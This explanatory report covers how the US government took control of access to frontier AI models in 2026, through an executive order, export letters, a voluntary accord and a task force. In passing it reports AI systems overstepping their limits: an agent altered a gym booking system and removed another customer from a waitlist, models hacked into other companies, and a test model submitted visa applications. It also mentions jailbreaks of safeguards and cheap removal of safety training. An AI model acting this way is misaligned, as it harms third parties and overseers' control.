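# Who may use the most capable AI: how policymakers weigh safety, competition, jobs and national security as models become agents

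## What access rules are and who has a stake in them

An access rule is any rule, contract term or official request that determines who may use an AI model, when, how or for what. Examples include a developer's terms of service, an export control, a clause in a military contract, and a White House request that a company delay a launch. Access rules matter most for the strongest models, because the skills that make those models valuable, such as finding flaws in software, are also useful to attackers. Until the middle of 2026, American developers made nearly all decisions about access themselves. The US government then took a direct part, starting with Executive Order 14409 in June. At the time, models were changing from programs that answer questions into agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps, using tools and permissions, with little human direction.

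Most of the argument concerns frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Adam Conner calls the term "a moving relative benchmark" in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank. Conner writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead, while Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also build frontier models. A moving benchmark makes rules hard to draft, because a fixed threshold that catches only the best models one year will catch many ordinary ones a few years later. The executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), instead has the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models to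 designate as a "covered frontier model", based on a classified test of cyber abilities.

A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model without its developer. If the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, the model is called open-weight. Otherwise, the developer keeps the weights private and sells access to the model.

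### The points of control

The first access rules apply before anyone outside the developer has heard of a new model. Developers largely control internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company before or without releasing it, but governments can restrict it too. In June 2026, a US Commerce Department directive barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models and expressly included the company's own foreign employees, as Louise Marie Hurel of the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, recounts in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* (2026).

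The next step may be a pre-release review, in which a government tests the model before the developer offers it to others. The American order invites developers to give federal agencies access for up to 30 days before any other outside organisation. The scheme is voluntary, so the developer formally controls this step, but the NSA decides which models it covers. In the European Union, the AI Office can require access to general-purpose models and evaluate them. RUSI contrasts these powers with the American ones because a published statute sets out the European powers.

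Trusted partners are organisations that may use a model before its general release. Anthropic chose its own partners for Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations its Mythos model for cybersecurity work, and OpenAI had a similar consortium, Daybreak. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) attributed that claim to two people familiar with the matter. A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve private companies' releases, so it is disputed who controls early access.

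Most customers use a frontier model through a paid website or application programming interface (API), which lets the customer's software send requests to a model on someone else's servers. The developer sets the price, writes the usage policy (its list of forbidden or limited uses) and can close an account. Governments can still affect when a model is released. Axios reported in *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad launch of GPT-5.6.

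Many businesses buy the same models through a hyperscaler, a company that runs very large cloud data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Either the developer that licenses the model or the cloud company that runs the customer's account can then cut off access. A government with authority over either company can use it to cut off the customer. Microsoft has tried to reassure European buyers by promising to go to court if any government orders it to suspend its cloud operations in Europe.

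A developer and a defence ministry negotiate the terms of a military contract. They mainly disagree about whether the developer's usage policy binds the ministry or the ministry may use the model for any lawful purpose. Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier judged to endanger national security. This designation bars or limits the use of a supplier's products in defence work.

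A developer that releases a model's weights for download makes the decision about access only once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can recall such a model, its safeguards are easier to remove, and people can run it where no one is watching. A government that wants to limit access to a capability therefore has to act before the developer releases the weights.

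### From closed to open release

Researchers worked out much of this vocabulary when the developer was usually the only party deciding. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months and studied the possible harms between stages. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, placed that episode on a range of six levels:

- **Fully closed:** nobody outside the developer can use the system. DeepMind's Gopher was one example.
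- **Staged:** the developer releases the system in steps, as with GPT-2.
- **Hosted:** people can type in requests and receive outputs, and do little else.
- **API:** customers can build software on the model and sometimes adapt it, while the developer tracks them and limits their rate of use.
- **Downloadable:** users get the weights, but the developer may hold back other parts, such as the training data.
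- **Fully open:** everything is available, as with BLOOM, a language model that more than 1,000 researchers built together.

Releasing a model more openly makes outside research and auditing easier but misuse harder to control. Solaiman argued that restricting access more tightly concentrates power in a few rich organisations. A partly open model can also leak. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, and the weights were circulating 12 days later.

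Structured access is a theory of how to hold that middle ground. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) starts from the fact that a model is both information, which people can copy and alter, and a tool, which they can use remotely. Holding back part of the information rarely works. For example, Microsoft researchers published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users could not generate text with it unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of the model. Under structured access, the developer keeps the model on its own servers and controls which of its abilities people can use.

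This gives the developer two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the system and for what. The developer builds some of them into the model and applies others through procedures such as vetting applicants. Controls on modification and reproduction stop customers from removing those limits or building a copy without them. The developer can also monitor how customers use the model, cut off those who break the rules, and withdraw an ability that proves harmful. One objection is that this centralises power in AI companies. Shevlane replied that other bodies could decide who gets access, or that governments could regulate those decisions. Four years later the US government began to do something similar, though by executive action and largely in secret.

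Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) turned these ideas into advice in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They granted that open-sourcing had so far done far more good than harm by allowing outside scrutiny, speeding up progress and spreading control. But they expected some future models to be too risky to open-source, at least at first, because a developer that finds a flaw after publishing a model cannot make anyone install the fix, and malicious users have good reason to avoid it. For such models they preferred staged release and structured access for researchers and auditors, with governments enforcing safety measures where the stakes were high enough.

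Removing safeguards can cost little, which supports their worry. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment that undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. Running a large published model can still be expensive. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the processors needed for Meta's much larger Llama 3.1 405B at $200,000 or more, before the cost of servers. Renting hardware lowers that barrier, and small models derived from DeepSeek's R1 could already run on a personal computer. But companies and states can make use of the largest published models sooner than a lone amateur can.

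### What changes when the model is an agent

All of this work is about how much access a person gets to a model, but with an agent, what the person has connected the model to matters just as much. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) counted a product as an agent only if it works with little oversight, breaks a broad goal into steps, changes things in its surroundings, and copes with loosely worded tasks. In practice, they looked for products that could use tools at least three times without help and could write to a computer as well as read from it.

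In August 2026, an AI assistant booking gym classes for a user in Australia made unapproved changes in the gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list. A chatbot would only have explained how to book. The Australian Signals Directorate, or ASD (2026), which advises the country on cyber security, noted that the user had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it. The agency had already warned in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) about agents that reach a goal through loopholes.

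The user learned nothing dangerous, so a rule about what a model may tell people would not have helped. The user had gained a tool that can act with whatever permissions the user grants, such as access to a login, a calendar or perhaps a payment card. The person who lost out had not chosen to use it. A chatbot often causes harm when somebody acts on its output, as Staufer and colleagues observe, whereas an agent can cause harm directly. One person can read only so many answers in a day but can run many copies of an agent at once, and some agents create subagents, according to ASD.

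For this reason, Toh and Jain would sort systems by autonomy as well as capability. Their autonomy scale has five levels, from a system that only answers prompts to one that can acquire resources, launch sub-agents or change its own deployment. A system that works for long periods with delegated authority would move towards their strictest tier even if its capability alone would not put it there. Developers of the underlying models still have a strong means of control, because nearly all of the 30 agents in the index relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. A developer that cuts off a model can also disable products that other companies have built on it.

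### Who wants what

Few of the parties to these decisions want one thing consistently.

| Stakeholder | What it wants from access rules | Where it is divided against itself |
|---|---|---|
| Security agencies, such as the NSA | To see the strongest models first and keep them from adversaries | Hospitals, banks and utilities need strong models to repair their own systems, so good defence also means spreading access |
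| Civilian regulators, such as the EU's AI Office and CAISI, the US Commerce Department's body for testing AI models | Reliable evidence about what models can do | Testers need developers to be candid, but developers are wary of opening up to a regulator |
| Developers | Early sales, predictable rules and control of their own terms | Some ask for clearer federal rules, yet lose sales when the government delays a launch |
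| Hyperscalers | To sell computing and models everywhere without interruption | American companies must obey US orders while promising foreign customers continuity |
| Military customers | The best models, for all lawful uses | The Pentagon wants the strongest models and has moved to exclude a company that makes some of them |
| Workers | A say in how employers use agents, and a share of the gains | A tool that helps one worker do more may let the employer hire fewer others |
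| Allied governments | Dependable access to American models | They seek closer access to American models while paying for domestic ones in case they lose it |

These wants reflect four aims. Safety means preventing harm from misuse and from models that malfunction. Competition means a market that newcomers can enter. Protecting jobs means protecting wages and early-career opportunities as well as the number of jobs. National security means guarding the country against adversaries and keeping ahead of them. Most people would endorse all four aims, but each pair conflicts in some cases.

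Safety and competition conflict over open-weight models, which do the most for poorly funded companies and researchers but can't be recalled once released. Safety and national security are hardest to reconcile when a developer limits the use of its models in autonomous weapons. The developer may regard the limit as a safeguard, while a military customer may regard it as a private veto over defence. National security and competition conflict over secrecy. Publishing a test might help an adversary, but Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported in September that large companies had read the government's review framework while most open-source developers had not.

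Protecting jobs can conflict with safety, competition and national security. Safety and job protection both favour human supervision, but an agent that makes fewer mistakes is also a better substitute for a worker. Cheap and wide access helps small firms compete with large ones, but it also lets both automate sooner. National security concerns add pressure to adopt AI quickly, while workers whose tasks are exposed to AI may want time to adjust. Executive Order 14409 lists faster adoption of AI "across government and industry" among the administration's achievements. How much workers stand to lose is uncertain. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, found no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing.

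## How the United States took control of access in 2026

Until the spring of 2026, the Trump administration had mostly removed rules on AI developers. President Trump revoked Joe Biden's main AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on the order he signed in June 2026, lists the revocation among his achievements, along with a July 2025 action plan that called for removing "onerous regulations". In December 2025 he signed an order to curb US states' power to regulate AI.

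The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, could already test major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after public release, under agreements with the two companies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, these agreements left out some frontier companies and did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

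The events that changed this policy began in April, when Anthropic limited its own model, Mythos Preview, to the companies and agencies in Project Glasswing so that they could fix vulnerabilities in their own systems and browsers. The model's apparent skill at hacking raised the question of who else should have it, as the London think tank Chatham House recounts in *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

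### Executive Order 14409

Officials and industry argued for weeks over the government's response. According to the Washington lobbying firm BGR, a draft order from May would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before the developer's other trusted partners received it. Some industry officials wanted 14 days. Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but called off the signing hours beforehand, reportedly because David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had raised concerns. He signed a revised version, with a 30-day window, on 2 June. There was no livestream or public ceremony, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

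The only other notable change BGR found was that the lead agencies now had to consult NIST through the Secretary of Commerce instead of directly. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at the firm and former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the shorter window "a minor win for the tech industry". He considered the rest of the order much the same, including parts that companies disliked. The government would still set the standard for a covered frontier model, and companies still feared that a voluntary system would later become mandatory.

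The order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to build a system for reviewing models before release. The text in the Federal Register lays out these steps:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyber operations. They also set the score at which a model becomes a covered frontier model.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. The Director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials.
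3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. The government has to protect the developer's confidential information and intellectual property, and guard against leaks by insiders.
4. The developer and the government work together to select the trusted partners that will have early access. The stated purposes are to promote secure innovation and to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

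Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer's partners get access, though news reports often describe them as a period before public launch. The public gets the model only after the partners' stage, for which the order sets no minimum or maximum length. If a developer used the full 30 days and then gave its partners a month, the public would receive the model about 60 days after the government did.

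The tests cover only cyber abilities, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not make a model a covered frontier model. The order lets the agencies set the threshold and share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". The Congressional Research Service suggests that participating companies may get closer cooperation on security from defence and civilian agencies, but may also face more probing questions about a model's design, training data and safety tests. Its briefing adds that federal systems holding sensitive details about many models could attract attackers.

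Other parts of the order are meant to widen access for defenders. CISA had 30 days to issue directives that would, among other things, help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The Treasury had the same deadline to form a clearinghouse with industry to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and decide which to fix first. The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, including those who use AI agents to gather data unlawfully for later criminal use.

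Three days later, Trump issued a memorandum, NSPM-11, which tells national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. Chatham House reports that the memorandum also tells agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their products.

The order's section on model review ends with a disclaimer that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new AI models. But the disclaimer applies only to that section, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after Trump signed the order.

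### The letters on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Export controls usually work through published lists, and any company that wants to send a listed item to certain destinations needs a licence. An is-informed letter is quicker and narrower because the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses it to tell one company that specific exports now need a licence, without first publishing a general rule.

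Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed such a letter to Anthropic on 12 June. The company now needed a licence to export or re-export its Mythos and Fable models, or to transfer them within a country. The requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to public reports cited in the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company prompted the letter by telling senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Someone who bypassed them could use the models to find previously unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them.

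The letter gave two legal grounds. One was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets the bureau require a licence if it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. But the licence requirement applied to foreign persons from every country, including allies. Commerce's earlier position was that remote use of cloud software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada soon sued to overturn the directive.

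The letter restricted only foreign persons' use of the models. But people can log in to a hosted model from anywhere, and an account does not reliably show a user's nationality. Anthropic announced that it could not block only foreign persons at short notice, and a day after the letter it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days.

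A second letter from Lutnick on 26 June partly restored access to Mythos 5. It exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement. Anthropic described the approved users as a group of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. In April, the company had decided for itself who would receive the model's predecessor, Mythos Preview, but now the Commerce Department was deciding which users to exempt.

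The exemption did not cover Fable 5, which Anthropic regards as the better protected of the two models and had offered more widely. For a few days, selected organisations could again use the model with weaker safeguards while Fable 5 remained off. On 30 June, Lutnick lifted the restrictions on both models in a third letter, 18 days after the first. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the government had worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models returned.

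Fable 5 was open to the public worldwide again by 1 July, but Mythos 5 was not. The formal licence requirement had gone, but Anthropic said it was coordinating with the government to extend access to Mythos 5 to a broader group, including international partners.

### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's next model went through a similar process without an export-control letter. In the week of the partial exemption for Mythos 5, two White House offices asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners before any wider release. A source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* identified them as the White House's science and technology policy office and the office of the National Cyber Director. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The government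 had intervened with Mythos 5 and Fable 5 when they were already in use.

The source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic switched off its models, and that officials had been able to preview what GPT-5.6 could do. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also discussed the release with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. The source said the administration had intervened because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability, and denied that officials were suddenly becoming stricter.

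Altman told employees in a memo that this was not OpenAI's "preferred long term model" for releases, and hoped to make GPT-5.6 widely available a couple of weeks later. On 26 June the company released a preview of three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna, to what it called a "small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". According to Mayer Brown, OpenAI said this was a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on the framework required by the executive order and on a repeatable process for later models.

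General release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. OpenAI had in effect completed the order's sequence more than three weeks before the framework was due, giving access first to the government, then to selected partners, then to the public. Google did part of the same. According to Forlini, the company announced on 21 July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model.

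### The August framework

The White House went over its draft framework with companies on 4 August, three days after the order's deadline. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies attended. Forlini reported that the White House did not plan to publish the document, so only companies that might take part would know the details. It was unclear whether the text was final, and attendees discussed holding another event about it.

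Some of the terms became public anyway in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026), which cited three unnamed people familiar with the policy. The reviews would cover cybersecurity risks in the most advanced models from American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. They would not apply to open-source or open-weight models, which developers in China and elsewhere were releasing in growing numbers. Those models did not yet match the best American ones.

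The executive order itself does not exclude open-weight models. It defines a covered frontier model by its cyber abilities, regardless of how the developer releases it. But under the terms that Dahlkamp and colleagues describe, the government would review a model that its developer kept on its own servers and not one that anyone could download, even if both had the same score on the classified tests.

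Taking part remained voluntary, but by then developers had seen the Commerce Department restrict two models by letter. In July, the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how such actions might affect companies' compliance with the order.

### The September accord

The June and July measures mainly concerned people who might misuse a model. Over the summer, attention turned to what models did without anyone asking. OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, in July, and Anthropic then disclosed three intrusions by its own models.

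Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had already proposed a shared testing body in a July essay, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. By mid-September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body that would test advanced models before deployment, according to CNN coverage cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Some developers were also calling for slower development. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from 17 to 20 September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said slowing development would be good.

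On 29 September, Trump met technology executives at the White House and signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with the leaders of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest cloud providers, did not sign. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

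Each company agreed to take four steps:

- Put in place "robust internal controls" to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
- Give an internal team the job of overseeing those controls.
- Hire an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work.
- Set up a committee of its board of directors to evaluate the reports of the internal and external auditors.

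The companies also promised to work to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The accord's four steps are meant to control what the model itself gains access to, including while the developer is still testing it. None of them restricts who may use a model or requires a developer to wait before releasing one. The June order, by contrast, was about which people and organisations receive a model, and when.

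Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball). The text says it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into laws and regulations. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) points out that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to.

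The signatories and the president's advisers read the accord differently. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a prominent advocate of slowing development, told reporters it was only "a start", and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta used the same words. Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) interprets this to mean that Sacks considered the job done. Trump had promised earlier that day to "never stifle" the technology's growth. He also said that about ten people would watch over the enterprise.

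### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced that group on 4 October as the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence; and Scott Kupor. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) also lists the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and Sacks as members. The force's main task is to report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities and to determine what the federal government should be responsible for.

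The 120 days began on 15 October, when the task force held its first official meeting and adopted a charter. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that members agreed to commission a study from the president's council of science and technology advisers. The study will assess risks to cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, risks in biology and other dual-use fields, and "model control and accountability". The members did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account of the meeting.

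Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord, while Michael is building a system through which companies will give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The leaders of the task force warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility."

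Clayton may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). That would resemble the body that Hassabis proposed in July.

The accord had come without dates. On 3 December, the task force met the six companies and agreed on the first ones, which the White House published that evening. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, set them out as follows:

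| Deadline | What each company has committed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team that tracks the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene an independent committee of its board to check compliance |

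The controls are supposed to monitor models "around critical areas" and keep them from entering digital or technical systems in unexpected ways, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) noted that nobody had defined the critical areas. It also reported that the companies would now deal with the task force through the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group.

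The commitments remain voluntary. The companies must hire their auditors by the end of December, but there is no deadline for finishing an audit. If the task force keeps to its schedule, its report is due around 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the date by which the boards aim to meet.

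## The national security case for government control

The officials who want the government to see the strongest models first have never set out their whole argument in one place. Parts of it appear in presidential documents, Commerce Department letters, speeches by National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, and the work of sympathetic analysts. Put together, it has four premises:

1. Strong models help attackers and defenders alike, so defenders need a head start.
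2. Only the state can test models against classified systems and secret knowledge of threats.
3. Foreign access, theft of weights and copying of outputs pass a model's abilities to rivals.
4. The state should not learn of a strategic capability from a product launch.

Supporters of this case conclude that the state should decide who gets the most capable models first. Researchers could test much of their argument, including whether head starts prevent attacks, whether government testers find dangers that companies miss, and how much rivals gain from using or copying American models. The claim about product launches is mainly a judgement about what a state owes its citizens, though it matters only if new models bring strategic surprises.

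### A head start for defenders

A model that finds a flaw in a program is equally useful to the company that wants to fix it and to a thief who wants to exploit it. The thief can act at once, but the company has to write a repair, test it and get customers to install it. Hurrying is risky because a faulty update can do widespread damage, as when one from the security firm CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world in 2024. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) argues that AI has so far sped up the discovery of flaws more than their repair. If everyone received a new model on the same day, attackers would probably benefit first. Kevin Mandia, founder of the security company Mandiant, predicted a near-term period in which "offense is uniquely advantaged", according to Axios.

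The proposed remedy is differential access, which means shaping who can use a model so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. Ee and Kraprayoon compare it to a quarantine that buys time to make and distribute a vaccine. Cairncross similarly said in September that the United States and its allies were "buying time for our systems to become more secure", according to CyberScoop's *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*.

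Anthropic had already chosen some early users for Project Glasswing, so the government needs a separate reason to choose them itself. One possible reason is that developers choose too narrowly. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt observe in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that Glasswing's launch partners included 12 major technology firms, while federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure seemed less involved. A small hospital or water utility may also lack the staff or money to use a strong model. Mythos, for example, cost roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models. Timothy Haugh, a former head of the NSA, expects poorly funded sectors to suffer most and thinks they will need federal help.

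A single company also can't make its competitors delay their releases. Within weeks of the Mythos announcement, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored close to it on cybersecurity tests. The Council on Foreign Relations analysis *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War to Itself* calls programmes like Glasswing "a strong start" but points to the fiduciary duties of developers that hope to go public. A government could ask every American developer to wait, but under a voluntary framework it can't be sure that they all will.

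Ee and Kraprayoon acknowledge that holding a model back delays its benefits, makes the developer's claims about it harder to check, and divides organisations into those that have it and those that do not. They also stress that a delay does little good unless defenders use it to repair their systems. Their argument is therefore a much stronger case for a government that delivers tools and engineers to weak defenders than for one that only keeps a list of approved users.

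### What only the state can test

A developer can test its model against public software and simulated networks, but it cannot test it on a classified military system without government permission. Nor does it know everything that intelligence agencies know about foreign hackers' targets and methods. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue that developers design their access programmes "without full visibility into the threat landscape". Only the government can find and repair flaws in the software it writes for its own use.

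Some evidence suggests that such tests matter. The law firm HSF Kramer cites press reports from June that Anthropic's Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems. If those reports are right, officials learned of weaknesses in their own systems that no public benchmark could have revealed.

Government testers may also get a version of the model that customers never see. In May, CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow developers to supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Testing only the protected version shows how well the safeguards work, while testing without them shows what the model could do for someone who stole the weights or got past the safeguards.

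Fable 5 casts some doubt on this premise. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters reporter Freifeld that the government had tested and approved the model before its release on 9 June. Experts at Amazon then found a way around its safeguards within days, according to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. If both accounts are correct, a private company found a weakness that government reviewers had missed.

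Officials concluded instead that a developer should not judge its own flaws. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities found with the technique minor and said that other public models could find them too. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position. A senior official told FOX Business that the company's "recklessness" in responding had led to the controls, while a source close to Anthropic denied that it had ever refused to fix a problem. Whoever was right, a company that has just launched a product has a financial reason to judge its flaws minor. That is a fair argument for an outside judge, but the judge need not be an intelligence agency. Secret knowledge is relevant to some tests, but outsiders could assess many jailbreaks without it.

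### How a model's abilities reach rivals

A foreign rival can gain from an American model in at least three ways. Its hackers can use the model through an ordinary account, its spies can steal the weights, and its engineers can copy the model's behaviour by distillation. In distillation, a company sends a model many requests and trains its own model on the answers, so it doesn't need the weights.

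In September the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the companies allegedly spread millions of requests over many accounts and cloud services, and used proxies to hide where the requests came from. Moonshot drew on 18 American models, including Fable 5, according to the agencies.

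Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had made a similar accusation in an April memo. He conceded that models built this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", Asia Times reported. But he warned that they could look comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, and that foreign developers could strip out the safeguards, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. On this view, an imperfect copy can still be dangerous because whoever makes it decides which safeguards to keep.

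The three routes call for different defences. Restricting customers makes a model harder to use and to distil, but does nothing about a spy inside the developer. To address that threat, the White House's June memorandum on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), directs agencies to offer companies help with vetting staff, securing data centres and sharing intelligence about threats. Early access can also increase the risk of theft. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt point out that a model reserved for a few defenders is a valuable target, and that its security then depends on every partner and contractor involved.

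The premise also supports delaying China's access better than it supports denying it permanently. Moonshot could query Fable 5 because Anthropic sold it to the public, and any model on general sale can be queried the same way. According to estimates cited by CFR, China's leading models are about three to eight months behind the best American ones. The CFR analysis recommends that the United States use that time to repair software, on the assumption that China will eventually get a model like Mythos.

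### Learning of a capability before launch

Governments commissioned the first atomic bombs and spy satellites, so they knew about them before anyone else. Private companies now build the strongest AI models, largely for commercial customers. Without early access, an intelligence agency could learn that a new model can break into its networks at the same time as potential attackers do.

NSPM-11 comes close to stating this worry when it tells agencies to speed up purchasing so that national security staff no longer work with weaker models than ordinary customers can get. *America's Defenders Need an AI Fast Lane*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, argues for quicker federal access and says that the government is "playing from behind". Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt report that, by the British government's assessment, the cyber capabilities of AI double every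 four months. If that pace held, an agency that took a year to buy a model would be three doublings behind, with an eighth of the cyber capability then available.

Advance notice is the least controversial of the government's requests, and it falls short of control because an agency can prepare for a model without choosing who else receives it. To justify making that choice, officials need the other premises, especially the claim that they know better than developers which users are safe and which defenders matter most.

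### Why a classified threshold and no statute

Executive Order 14409 gives no reason for classifying the test used to decide which models count as covered frontier models. One likely reason is that a realistic test of hacking ability may contain working attacks or show which systems the government considers vulnerable, and publishing it would give adversaries that information. Another is that developers could train their models on published questions, which would inflate the scores, or tune a model to fall just short of the threshold and avoid review.

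Secrecy also creates problems for the companies. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that developers may not know in advance whether a model will qualify, and that the public will not be able to comment on the criteria, although it usually can when federal agencies set standards. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues advise developers to consider whether their staff will need security clearances to take part.

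Secrecy is much easier to justify for the test questions than for the rest of the system. Publishing how a company can contest a decision, or how officials choose trusted partners, would not help anyone break into a network. The reasons for keeping a test secret therefore do not explain why the White House also decided against publishing the August framework.

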